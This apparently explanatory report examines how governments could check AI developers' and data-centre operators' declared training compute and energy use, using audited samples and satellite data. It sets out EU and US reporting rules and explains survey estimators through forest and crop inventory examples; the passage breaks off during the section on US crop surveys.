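# Checking AI developers' declared compute and energy totals with audited samples and satellite data

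## What do AI developers and data-centre operators have to declare?

AI developers and data-centre operators report figures about their own activity, called declared totals, such as the computation used to develop a model or the electricity a building used in a year. Governments want them to plan power grids and identify models that need closer supervision, but have few ways to check whether the totals are right.

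In principle, data-centre totals could be estimated the way countries estimate their forests. Nobody can measure every tree in a country, so a national forest inventory sends crews to a small random sample of plots and combines their measurements with a satellite map of the whole country. This gives an estimate of the national total with a margin of error that can be calculated. For data centres, inspectors would visit the sampled sites, and the satellite images would show buildings. No published scheme does this for AI as a whole. How well it would work depends first on what companies have to declare, and to whom.

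### Compute, power and energy

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP its developer used to train it. These numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format most common in training.

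Chips run below their top speed for part of every training run because they spend time fetching data or waiting for other chips to finish. Utilisation is the share of their theoretical maximum speed that they deliver in practice. A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and take about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the same run would take about 39 days.

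Power is the rate at which equipment draws electricity, and energy is power multiplied by time. A load of 1 megawatt (MW) uses 1 megawatt-hour (MWh) in an hour and 8,760 MWh if it runs all year. A "100 MW data centre" in a news report usually means a site whose supply could carry 100 MW, which may be more than the servers draw on a given day. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives US data-centre use in 2023 as about 176 terawatt-hours, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. A terawatt-hour is a million MWh, so this is an average draw of about 20,000 MW.

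IT power is the electrical power that servers and network equipment draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy use of its IT equipment. A site that takes 12 MWh from the grid for every 10 MWh its IT equipment uses has a PUE of 1.2, and a site with no overheads would have a PUE of 1.0. In the invented training run, suppose each chip, with its share of the server around it, draws 1.3 kilowatts (kW). The IT power is then 13 MW, so the IT equipment uses about 9,000 MWh over the 29 days, and the building uses roughly 10,800 MWh at a PUE of 1.2.

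In Europe, that run would have to appear in two declarations. The developer would report 10^25 FLOP for the model. The operator would include the run's 10,800 MWh in the building's energy total for the year, which also covers the servers' other work.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 generally requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation for each model. Under Annex XI, this must include the computing resources used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. The European Commission treats training compute of 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, a model is classed as having systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Providers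 of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty.

Developers rarely know their training compute exactly. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) therefore let providers choose how to calculate it, as long as they judge their estimate accurate to within 30%. The total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, as well as for the main training run.

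A 30% margin makes a declared figure hard to check. If a developer declares 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. An inspector whose estimate was 25% above the declared value would have found a discrepancy, but that alone would not show a breach. Adding up several models reduces the percentage error only if the errors differ between models. If ten models of equal size each had an independent error of about 30%, the errors would partly cancel and the total would be off by about 10%, but if the developer used the same mistaken assumption for all ten, the total would be off by the full 30%.

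If a provider does not know how much energy a model consumed, Annex XI allows it to estimate the figure in its documentation from the computing resources used. A developer that rents its servers may well have no meter readings and rely on such an estimate. Its compute and energy figures will then agree even if both are wrong, because it calculated the energy figure from the compute figure.

Providers do not have to publish this documentation, but they must give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but not their training compute. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents and any further information it needs to judge compliance, and it can evaluate a model directly, through a programming interface or by looking at the source code. It can fine a provider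 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incorrect or misleading answers. But the Act has no provision for Commission staff to enter a data centre and read the meters, so a check on training compute would start from records the developer supplies.

A separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report once a year. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. A 2024 Commission regulation requires the reports to include installed IT power, floor area, total energy use, the energy use of the IT equipment and water consumption. Dividing total energy use by the energy use of the IT equipment gives the power usage effectiveness (PUE).

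The 500 kW threshold refers to capacity. A site of that size running at full load all year would use 4,380 MWh of IT energy, less than half of what the invented training run used in a month. The reporting duty therefore covers sites far smaller than those that matter for frontier AI. This helps a checker, because a list that includes small sites is less likely to miss a large one.

The returns go into a European database. The Commission publishes totals for each member state and for the EU, but keeps individual sites' figures confidential. Member states enforce the directive and set their own penalties, and there is no EU inspectorate for the sites under the directive. The returns also don't show whose models the servers trained. Many AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies, and many buildings house several tenants' machines, so an operator's electricity figure may cover a dozen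 customers, and one developer's training runs may be spread across several operators.

### The United States

No US federal law requires developers to declare their training compute. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required this for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier-AI law uses the same threshold only to determine which developers it covers. Those developers must publish safety documents but don't have to publish their training compute.

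Reporting of electricity use is further along. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, began with three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies that operate data centres in these places and planned to ask each for the energy use of at least one site.

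EIA ran the pilots to find out which questions operators can answer well. In a letter of 9 April to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) listed the topics: annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, floor area, year of construction, cooling, PUE and server details. No site would get all the questions. The agency planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by 30 September. It did not regard the results as official statistics.

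EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872 (the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey), in the Federal Register on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the fullest account of the notice. The form would go to every US data centre with an IT design capacity of 1 MW or more. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year, starting in 2027 with 2026 data, and estimates that this will take them 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours per return. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

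The definition of a data centre will affect any later sample. EIA's letter defines a facility as a dedicated building, or a marked-off part of one, that mainly houses servers, together with the power, cooling and network systems that support them. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal, the survey also covers multi-building campuses with shared power and cooling. One return might cover a 1 MW server room and another a campus several hundred times as large.

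It is not yet clear whether operators will have to answer. Voltgrid News found nothing about this in the notice, and no list of questions. A compulsory form seems more likely than a voluntary one. Tristan Abbey, EIA's administrator, described the pilots in the agency's April letter as a step towards a nationwide mandatory survey, and the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 gives the agency authority to demand data from major energy consumers. However, the Office of Management and Budget, which vets federal questionnaires, has yet to approve the form. If answering stays voluntary, operators will be able to choose which sites they report to the government.

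EIA has a reason to go slowly. In February 2024 it began collecting data on cryptocurrency miners' electricity use under an emergency authorisation. The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, sued because the agency had skipped the full review and because, in the group's view, some questions involved proprietary data, Utility Dive reported. EIA withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had collected. Data-centre operators have at least as much to protect, and a survey that has gone through a full comment period will be harder to challenge in court.

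The survey's confidentiality rules limit its use as a check on individual companies. Under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, EIA would publish only aggregates and could use the answers only for statistical purposes. It could not give a site's return to a regulator to compare with the operator's other declarations unless the operator agreed. This protection makes honest answers more likely, but an outside checker would see only a national total, not the 1,400 figures behind it, and would need separate legal authority to audit a site.

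Utilities are another source of figures. President Trump signed a broad law on energy permits on 3 December 2026, according to The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Utilities would have to report the electricity they sell to data centres as a separate item, Edwards (2026) wrote in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, citing a fact sheet from one of the bill's sponsors. 商傳媒 adds that the EIA must change Form 861, the annual return that utilities file, to include computing loads.

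The reporting unit there is the utility, which sells the electricity and has its own meters and bills. A checker can compare its sales figure with the consumption a data-centre operator declares on another form, which makes understatement easier to detect. But utility sales exclude electricity that a site generates for itself, for example from gas turbines behind the meter.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, has approved a proposal that requires utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads, 商傳媒 reports. The requirement extends to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The register could show whether a large site is missing from EIA's list, though it contains no audited consumption figures.

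### The cost of checking everything

None of these rules produces a company-wide total. The AI Act covers individual models, the European directive and Form EIA-872 cover individual sites, and Form 861 covers utilities. Large cloud companies publish company-wide electricity figures in their sustainability reports, but they generally don't separate AI from search, storage and other uses. To learn how much compute one developer used in a year, a government would have to combine returns designed for other purposes.

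Outside researchers have even less information, because they don't have the returns. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes studies that had to estimate consumption from too little primary data. Their estimates of the energy for one query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. ARI wants Congress to make reporting mandatory, with separate figures for IT equipment and cooling, and for training models and running them for users.

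Better forms would narrow that range, but they wouldn't ensure that the answers are true. In every scheme except the utilities' returns, respondents report on their own conduct. They may understate a figure to stay below a threshold or avoid a dispute with neighbours over the grid, or overstate it to impress investors or secure a larger power connection. Honest mistakes are probably more common than either. An operator may leave out a building, count the cooling twice or report capacity instead of consumption.

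An audited value is the figure that an inspector establishes for one site or other sampled unit from meters, logs or a visit. Auditing every site would settle whether the declared totals are right, but it would be expensive. EIA's estimate of 8.7 hours, or about $830 a return at the agency's hourly rate, covers only the operator's work on the form. If, for illustration, an inspection took four people a week, or 160 hours, inspecting 1,400 sites once a year would take 224,000 hours. That is full-time work for about 110 inspectors, and it would verify only electricity. Training compute would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to read the job logs of training runs, which are among the records that AI companies guard most closely.

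Eight inspectors working at that pace could audit about 100 sites a year, giving them 100 values to compare with a declared total for 1,400 sites. Whether those 100 sites represent the other 1,300 depends on how the inspectors chose them and on what the regulator can learn cheaply about the rest.

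## How does model-assisted estimation get a national total from a small sample and a satellite map?

Foresters, like the inspectors, have to estimate a total from a small sample, but on a larger scale. In the part of Minnesota that McRoberts, Liknes and Domke (2014) studied in *Using a remote sensing-based, percent tree cover map to enhance forest inventory*, US Forest Service crews measure about one plot for every 1,200 hectares, so the plots cover less than a ten-thousandth of the land.

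An invented forest of 1,000 one-hectare plots shows how the method works. Foresters want to know the forest's average biomass, the weight of its trees in tonnes per hectare (t/ha), but can afford to measure only 50 plots. They also have auxiliary data, which is cheap information known for every plot. Here, it is the light each plot reflects to a satellite. A model uses this light to predict the biomass of each plot, and the 1,000 predictions make up the map.

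### The random sample on its own

The foresters begin with a list of all the plots, the sampling frame, and draw a probability sample, in which every plot on the list has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If they draw 50 of the 1,000 plots by lottery, each plot's chance is 0.05. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator turns the 50 measurements into a total for the whole forest:

estimated total = Σₛ yᵢ / πᵢ

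Here yᵢ is the measured biomass of plot i, πᵢ (the Greek letter pi) is the plot's chance of selection, and Σₛ means "add up over the sampled plots". Dividing by 0.05 is the same as multiplying by 20, so each measured plot stands for itself and 19 others. The chances can differ between plots. If the foresters gave a plot of giant trees a chance of 0.5, its biomass would be multiplied by 2 instead of 20. When the chances are equal, dividing the estimated total by the total number of plots, measured or not, gives the sample average.

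This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the lottery could have produced is the true total. *Why ecosystem characteristics predicted from remotely sensed data are unbiased and biased* (Ståhl, Gobakken and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the lottery picks plot i and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then Σᵤ Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ, where Σᵤ is the sum over all plots in the forest. Only Iᵢ is random, and its average over many lotteries is πᵢ. This cancels the πᵢ in the denominator, leaving Σᵤ yᵢ, the true total.

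The proof assumes nothing about the trees, so it holds even if they grow in clumps or a few plots hold most of the biomass. Statisticians call this design-based inference because its validity depends on the random selection of the sample, not on a model being true. McRoberts and colleagues list three requirements: a random selection scheme, a known, nonzero chance of selection for every unit, and a single fixed value that the crew records for each unit.

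An unbiased method can still give a poor estimate in any one draw. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter from one lottery to another:

variance of the total = Σᵤ Σᵤ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) × (yᵢ/πᵢ) × (yⱼ/πⱼ)

The double sum runs over every pair of plots, including each plot paired with itself, and πᵢⱼ is the chance that plots i and j are both in the sample. For a simple lottery and an average instead of a total, this shrinks to

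variance of the mean = (1 − n/N) × S² / n

where N is the number of plots in the forest, n is the number in the sample, and S is the spread (standard deviation) of biomass between plots. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that comes from having drawn one random sample and not another.

If the spread is 60 t/ha, the standard error is 60/√50, or about 8.5 t/ha. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 t/ha, on either side of the estimate. This calculation omits the finite-population correction (1 − n/N), which would lower the standard error to 8.3 t/ha. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, halving it takes four times as many plots.

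Most inventories lay their plots out on a regular grid, so two neighbouring plots can never be in the same sample. That makes πᵢⱼ zero for many pairs, and the sample can't give an unbiased estimate of the variance. Most inventories use the lottery formula anyway, which McRoberts and colleagues say usually overstates the variance. Opsomer, Breidt and colleagues (2007) had the same problem in the mountains of Utah, so in *Model-assisted estimation of forest resources with generalized additive models* they tested their estimator on an artificial forest.

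### Adding the map

A model-assisted estimator adds up the model's predictions for all the plots and then corrects the sum with the sample. The simplest version is the difference estimator, for which the foresters must fix the predictions before they draw the sample, for example by building the model from another region's plots:

estimated total = Σᵤ ŷᵢ + Σₛ eᵢ / πᵢ

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted biomass of plot i, and eᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ is its residual, the measured value minus the prediction. The first sum is the map's total, and the second is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of how far that total falls short of the true total.

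In the invented forest, the map's average is 150 t/ha. On the 50 measured plots, the crews find an average of 6 t/ha more than the map predicts. The estimate is therefore 150 + 6 = 156 t/ha, or 156,000 tonnes for the whole forest.

The variance formula is the earlier one with residuals in place of biomass:

variance of the total = Σᵤ Σᵤ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ) × (eᵢ/πᵢ) × (eⱼ/πⱼ)

For a simple lottery, the variance of the mean is (1 − n/N) × Sₑ²/n, where Sₑ is the spread of the residuals. If the map captures enough of the difference between rich and poor plots to bring the spread down from 60 to 30 t/ha, the standard error is 30/√50, or about 4.2 t/ha, compared with 8.5 without the map. Without a map, the foresters would need 200 plots to do as well. (With the finite-population correction in both calculations, they would need about 174.)

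Foresters call the ratio of the two variances the relative efficiency, which is 4 here. Much smaller values can still be useful. McRoberts and colleagues point out that at a relative efficiency of 1.12, an inventory without the map would need 12% more plots for the same precision, at about $500 a plot.

The difference estimator is unbiased even if the map is wrong. The map's total is the same whichever plots are randomly selected. The correction is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate, so its average over all possible samples is Σᵤ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ), the true total minus the map's total. Adding the map's total to the correction therefore gives the true total on average.

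A forest of three plots is small enough that we can list every possible sample. Plots A, B and C have true values of 100, 160 and 220 t/ha, which average 160, and the foresters can measure only one plot. Map 1's predictions are too high for every plot. Map 2 has the same three predictions but swaps those for plots A and C.

| Plot the lottery picks | True value | Map 1 prediction | Estimate with map 1 | Map 2 prediction | Estimate with map 2 |
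|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 130 | 190 − 30 = 160 | 240 | 190 − 140 = 50 |
| B | 160 | 200 | 190 − 40 = 150 | 200 | 190 − 40 = 150 |
| C | 220 | 240 | 190 − 20 = 170 | 130 | 190 + 90 = 280 |
| Average | 160 | 190 | 160 | 190 | 160 |

Both maps average 190, which is 30 too high, but the estimates made with each map average exactly 160, the true value. Every prediction on map 1 is at least 20 too high, yet no estimate made with it is more than 10 away from the truth. The correction removes any error that is the same everywhere, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on how much the errors vary from plot to plot.

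With map 2, the estimates range from 50 to 280, compared with 100 to 220 if the foresters ignore the map. A useless map normally leaves the variance about the same, but a misleading one can increase it. Ståhl, Saarela and colleagues, in *Use of models in large-area forest surveys*, call this a theoretical possibility when a model is extremely poor. The foresters would at least notice the problem, because the residuals in a sample of reasonable size would be large, and so would the standard error calculated from them.

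### Why the map's total is not enough

The sum of a map's predictions over every hectare differs from the true total by −Σᵤ eᵢ, the sum of all the residuals with its sign reversed. The size of this error can't be determined from the map alone, and finer pixels don't reduce it. In the invented forest, the predictions add up to 150,000 tonnes, about 6,000 below the corrected estimate. The foresters can estimate this gap only because they measured 50 random plots, and their estimate is imprecise, with a correction of 6 t/ha and a standard error of 4.2 t/ha.

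A model can go wrong because its equation has the wrong form or because its builders had no field data from some kinds of forest. Ståhl and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that people who make large satellite maps rarely check them for bias, because checking requires field measurements from all parts of the area.

The Minnesota figures show that a map can look accurate for a whole region despite such errors in individual counties. McRoberts and colleagues fitted a single model of timber volume to plots from five counties. Correcting the map with the field plots raised its regional average by only 0.4 cubic metres per hectare, from 62.2 to 62.6. But the correction raised one county's average from 70.2 to 89.0 and lowered another's from 64.7 to 55.3.

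Even a correct model produces a map that shows less variation in biomass than the forest has. Plots that look the same from above may hold different amounts of wood, and the model can predict only their average. Its predictions are therefore too high for the plots with the least biomass and too low for those with the most, as Ståhl and colleagues show, and the effect is stronger when the link between image and biomass is weaker. The errors roughly cancel in a total for the whole forest, but the map's total for the tenth of plots with the most biomass is too low.

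### Fitting the model to the same sample

Foresters often have no earlier data from which to build a model, so they fit one to the plots they have just measured. The generalised regression estimator does this with a straight line or its equivalent in several variables. With one satellite measurement x, the prediction is ŷᵢ = â + b̂xᵢ. For a simple lottery, the slope is

b̂ = Σₛ (xᵢ − x̄ₛ)(yᵢ − ȳₛ) / Σₛ (xᵢ − x̄ₛ)²

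where x̄ₛ and ȳₛ are the sample averages, and the intercept is â = ȳₛ − b̂x̄ₛ. If the plots had unequal chances, each one gets a weight of 1/πᵢ in these sums. The foresters then put the predictions into the same formula as before. With a straight line and equal chances, it simplifies to

estimated mean = ȳₛ + b̂ × (x̄ − x̄ₛ)

where x̄ is the average of x over the whole forest. If the lottery happened to pick plots that look greener than average, the second term corrects for it. This version needs only the forest-wide average of x, whereas more flexible models need x for every plot.

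The online textbook chapter *Model-assisted estimation* tests this method on a data set for Eastern Amazonia that has a biomass value for every cell, so the true average is known to be 225.0 in the chapter's units. One random sample of 100 cells had an average biomass of 246.5. The satellite variable, the logarithm of reflected short-wave infrared light, averaged 6.347 in the sample and 6.415 over the region, a difference of 0.068. The fitted slope of biomass against this variable was −237.1, so the correction was −237.1 × 0.068, or about −16.1, which lowered the estimate to 230.4. Over 10,000 such samples, the estimates averaged 224.9, and their variance was less than a third of the variance without the satellite data.

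That gain depends only on r, the correlation between x and biomass. In large samples, the regression estimator's variance is 1 − r² times that of the plain sample average. A correlation of about 0.87 is needed to halve the standard error, as in the invented forest. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall by only 13%.

The regression version has no exact variance formula, as *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) notes. The usual approximation puts the sample's residuals into the formula for the difference estimator. A refinement gives each residual a weight:

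gᵢ = 1 + (x̄ − x̄ₛ)(xᵢ − x̄ₛ) / Sₓ²

estimated variance of the mean = (1 − n/N) × Σₛ gᵢ²eᵢ² / (n(n − 1))

Here Sₓ² is the variance of x in the sample. Plots get weights above 1 if the random draw picked too few of their kind. In the Amazon sample, the weights raised the standard error from 4.46 to 4.55. *On the model-assisted regression estimators using remotely sensed auxiliary data* (McRoberts, Næsset and colleagues, 2022) compared the two versions on an artificial population and 11 inventory data sets from six countries, and found the weighted version more accurate.

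The regression estimator is also only approximately unbiased. The proof for the difference estimator needs predictions that stay the same whichever plots the lottery picks, and here they change with every sample. An, Dagdoug and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data*, give the resulting bias:

bias of the mean = −(1/N) × Σᵤ Cov(Iᵢ/πᵢ, ŷᵢ)

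The covariance, Cov, measures how far a plot's prediction shifts when the plot is in the sample. In linear regression, one plot among hundreds barely changes the fitted line, so the bias shrinks as the sample grows. A nearest-neighbour model predicts each plot from the sampled plots most like it. A sampled plot is its own nearest neighbour, so its prediction is pulled towards its own measured value, and a larger sample doesn't change that. In one of the simulations by An and colleagues, nearest-neighbour estimates were still 1.7% too low with 1,000 sampled units. This bias made their average squared error 61% larger than if the model had not been used.

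Overfitting is a more serious danger in practice. A model with 50 adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through 50 measured plots. All 50 residuals are then zero, and so is the calculated standard error, although the predictions for the other 950 plots may be terrible. Milder cases are harder to notice. An and colleagues drew 20,000 samples from each of several invented populations with 20 auxiliary variables and compared the calculated variance with the true scatter of the estimates. These are their results for samples of 200 from a population of 1,000, where the true relationship was a straight line:

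| Model | Error in the calculated variance | How often the 95% interval held the truth | The same, with cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −19% | 92% | 95% |
| Nearest neighbours | −32% | 89% | 95% |
| Random forest | −67% | 74% | 95% |
| Single regression tree | −80% | 61% | 95% |

A regression tree sorts units into small groups using yes-or-no questions, and a random forest averages many such trees. If the estimated variance is 67% too low, the standard error is 42% too low. With 1,000 sampled units, the error in the variance estimate shrank to 5% for linear regression but stayed at 68% for the random forest.

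Cross-fitting, in the last column, means splitting the sample in two, fitting the model to one half to predict the other, and then swapping the halves. Every residual then comes from a model that was not fitted to that unit. This loses some precision, because each model is fitted to only half the data. For linear regression in the same simulation, the average squared error rose from 39% to 44% of what it would have been without auxiliary data. Sanguiao Sande and Zhang (2020), in *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling*, use repeated subsampling to make estimates from machine-learning models exactly unbiased.

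In one simulated case where the true relationship was strongly curved, linear regression with 200 sampled units did 12% worse than using no model, because it estimated 21 coefficients that explained almost nothing. A survey with 100 audited units, which eight inspectors could manage in a year, should probably fix its predictions in advance or fit only one or two coefficients.

### Methods that need the model to be right

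Model-based inference leaves out the correction. Its estimated total is Σᵤ ŷᵢ, the sum of the map, sometimes with measured values in place of predictions on the plots that crews visited. It gets its margin of error from a different source of randomness. In design-based inference the forest is fixed and the sample is random. In model-based inference the biomass of each plot is itself random, a draw from a process that the model describes. For a straight line with one satellite measurement,

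variance of the mean = Var(â) + 2x̄ Cov(â, b̂) + x̄² Var(b̂)

This is the uncertainty in the fitted line at the forest's average value of x. With several measurements, this becomes x̄ᵀ Cov(β̂) x̄, where x̄ is the list of their averages, starting with a 1 for the intercept, ᵀ turns that list from a column into a row, and Cov(β̂) is the table of variances and covariances of the fitted coefficients. Ståhl and colleagues explain that the formula can leave out the plots' individual deviations from the line because they nearly cancel in a large area.

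The standard error calculation doesn't account for whether a straight line was the right choice. If crews measured only plots near roads, where loggers had taken some of the large trees but left the canopy looking much the same from above, the model would predict too little biomass for the rest of the forest. The plots near the roads might still lie close to the fitted line, and the calculated standard error would then be small.

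If every prediction in the invented forest were 10 t/ha higher, the map's average and the model-based estimate would both rise from 150 to 160 t/ha. The difference estimator would still give 156 t/ha, because the average residual would fall from +6 to −4.

Model-based inference doesn't need a probability sample, which is a large practical advantage. Ståhl and colleagues mention forests without roads, private land that crews may not enter, and places too dangerous to visit. A regulator that can't choose which data centres to inspect would be in a similar position. The method can also be very precise if the model is good.

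Hybrid inference is for cases where even the auxiliary data are too expensive to collect everywhere, such as laser scans from aircraft. Foresters scan a random sample of m plots, predict the biomass of each one with a model, and average the predictions. Zheng, Hou and colleagues, in *Nexus of certain model-based estimators in remote sensing forest inventory*, give the variance for a simple lottery as the sum of a sampling part and a model part. For a straight line it is

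variance of the mean = Sŷ²/m + [Var(â) + 2x̄ₘ Cov(â, b̂) + x̄ₘ² Var(b̂)]

where Sŷ is the spread of the predictions among the scanned plots and x̄ₘ is the average of x over them. The first term reflects which plots the aircraft happened to scan, and it disappears if the aircraft scans the whole forest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that ordinary model-based inference is a special case of the hybrid kind. The randomness protects only the sampling of the auxiliary data, so a wrong model still biases the result.

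| | Model-assisted | Model-based | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of field measurements | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Auxiliary data | For all units, or their average if the model is linear | For all units, or their average if the model is linear | For a random sample of units |
| Effect of a wrong model | Lower precision | Bias | Bias |
| Source of the margin of error | Random choice of measured units | Uncertainty in the model's coefficients | Random choice of scanned units, plus uncertainty in the coefficients |

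The model-assisted and model-based estimates are identical if crews have measured a random sample and the model's weighted residuals in that sample sum to zero. The residuals always sum to zero when every unit had the same chance of being sampled and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares.

### The same estimator in machine learning

The difference estimator dates from the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers came to it later, because they had models that could label millions of texts or images but only a few hundred labels from human experts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for combining the two. To estimate an average, they correct the mean of all the predictions by the mean error on the expert-labelled items, which they call the rectifier. They acknowledge that this is the survey statisticians' difference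 estimator, and they extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, argues that machine-learning researchers have not fully recognised the connection and could borrow much more from survey sampling. A later version of the method, PPI++, matches the generalised regression estimator:

estimated mean = ȳₛ + λ × (average prediction for all units − average prediction in the sample)

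With λ = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. The best λ is the slope from regressing the true values on the predictions, so a useless map gets a λ near zero and adds little error to the estimate.

The two traditions differ in what they treat as random. Prediction-powered inference usually treats all the units as draws from an unlimited population, which gives a 95% interval of

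estimate ± 1.96 × √(σₑ²/n + σ_f²/N)

where σₑ is the spread of the prediction errors and σ_f is the spread of the predictions. A forest inventory has predictions for every plot in the one forest it cares about, so it can drop the second term. If the spread of the predictions in the invented forest were 52 t/ha, that term would raise the standard error from 4.2 to about 4.5.

Mozer also warns that a single correction for the whole population can leave estimates for parts of it biased, which applies to both traditions. If a model's average error differs between two groups, one pooled correction leaves a bias in the comparison between them, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it. In Minnesota, the region-wide correction of 0.4 cubic metres per hectare would have left the first county's estimate about 18 too low. Estimating a separate correction for each group solves this, but it requires enough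 measured units in every group. An industry-wide sample of 100 data centres might include only a handful that belong to any one company.

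## What happened when the method was used on forests, crops and methane?

Government agencies have combined remote sensing with small ground samples since the 1970s. The method worked well for forests in Alaska and for crops in the United States. An estimate of the Soviet wheat crop made without a ground sample came within 1% of the official figure, but the analysts could not tell how much of the agreement was luck. In British Columbia, aerial surveys of oil and gas sites suggested that methane emissions were about twice what the Canadian government had reported.

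### Forests in interior Alaska

Interior Alaska has about 46 million hectares of forest and few roads. US Forest Service crews reach almost every plot by helicopter, at about $10,000 a plot, twenty times the cost in Minnesota. They therefore measure only one plot for every 12,140 hectares, a fifth of the agency's standard density. To make up for the missing plots, a NASA aircraft scans the forest with lidar, a laser instrument that measures the height of the trees.

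The aircraft also covers only a sample of the land. In the Tanana unit, an area slightly larger than England, it flew parallel strips 400 metres wide and about 9.2 kilometres apart, which included every field plot but only about 4% of the land. *Model-assisted estimation of domain totals, areas, and densities* (Andersen, Ståhl and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to estimate a regional total in two stages. First, within each strip, a model predicts biomass from tree height at points 200 metres apart, and the field plots in the strip supply the correction, as in the difference estimator. Second, the strips are used to represent the land between them. A satellite map divides the region into evergreen forest, mixed forest, deciduous forest and everything else, and each class is weighted by its share of the area, a method called post-stratification.

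Nobody knows the true biomass of the Tanana unit, so Andersen and colleagues built an artificial forest of 2.7 million points that resembled it. They drew 10,000 samples at each of three plot densities and compared their method with the Forest Service's standard one, which uses the plots and the land-cover map but no lidar. These are the standard errors for total biomass, as percentages of the true total:

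| Field plots | True standard error without lidar | True standard error with lidar | Average calculated standard error with lidar | How often the 95% interval held the truth, with lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the real density | 4.6% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 93% |
| Half as many | 6.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 91% |
| A quarter as many | 9.2% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 83% |

At the actual sampling density, lidar lowered the standard error by nearly a third. To match that precision without lidar, the Forest Service would need 2.1 times as many plots. The Tanana unit has 690 forested plots (Andersen 2021, *Using advanced airborne remote sensing as a sampling tool*), so the agency would have to add about 760, at a cost of about $7.6 million. Andersen and colleagues put the cost of the lidar flights at $50 a kilometre, which they consider cautious. Flying strips 9.2 kilometres apart would therefore cost roughly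 $0.7 million.

The calculated standard errors are less reliable. With a quarter of the plots, they were 30% too low on average, because too few plots remained to divide among the strips and the four land-cover classes. When the researchers left out the classes, the true standard error rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%, and the 95% interval contained the true value 93% of the time. A regulator with only 100 audited data centres would probably do better with this simpler version.

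Small samples may also explain why an earlier test looked more impressive. In 2014 the USDA Forest Service ran a pilot with 98 field plots on about a million hectares, described in its report *Forests of the Tanana Valley State Forest and Tetlin National Wildlife Refuge*. Andersen reports in *Using airborne and satellite remote sensing to support forest inventory in interior Alaska* that lidar and the model-assisted estimator cut the relative standard error in these two areas by 50% to 75%. Those standard errors were probably calculated from the sample, and if so, part of the gain could be the same kind of understatement.

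Lidar improved estimates of forest area much less than estimates of biomass. On the real plots, tree height had a correlation of 0.89 with biomass but only 0.42 with the share of the plot that counted as forest land. In the simulation at the real density, lidar reduced the standard error for forest area by about 10%. Getting the same reduction without lidar would take 1.23 times as many plots, so lidar still saves money at $10,000 a plot.

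The Forest Service has adopted the design. It began full implementation in 2016 and, according to a 2019 presentation, planned about 4,642 plots across all of interior Alaska, with completion expected in 2026 (USDA Forest Service, 2019).

### Crops in the United States

The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, began using satellite images to estimate crop areas in the 1970s. For its ground sample, the June Area Survey, NASS divides the land into segments of about a square mile. Each June, interviewers visit about 9,000 of them to record what farmers have planted and on how many acres. The segments cover all the land, so every field is in the sampling frame.

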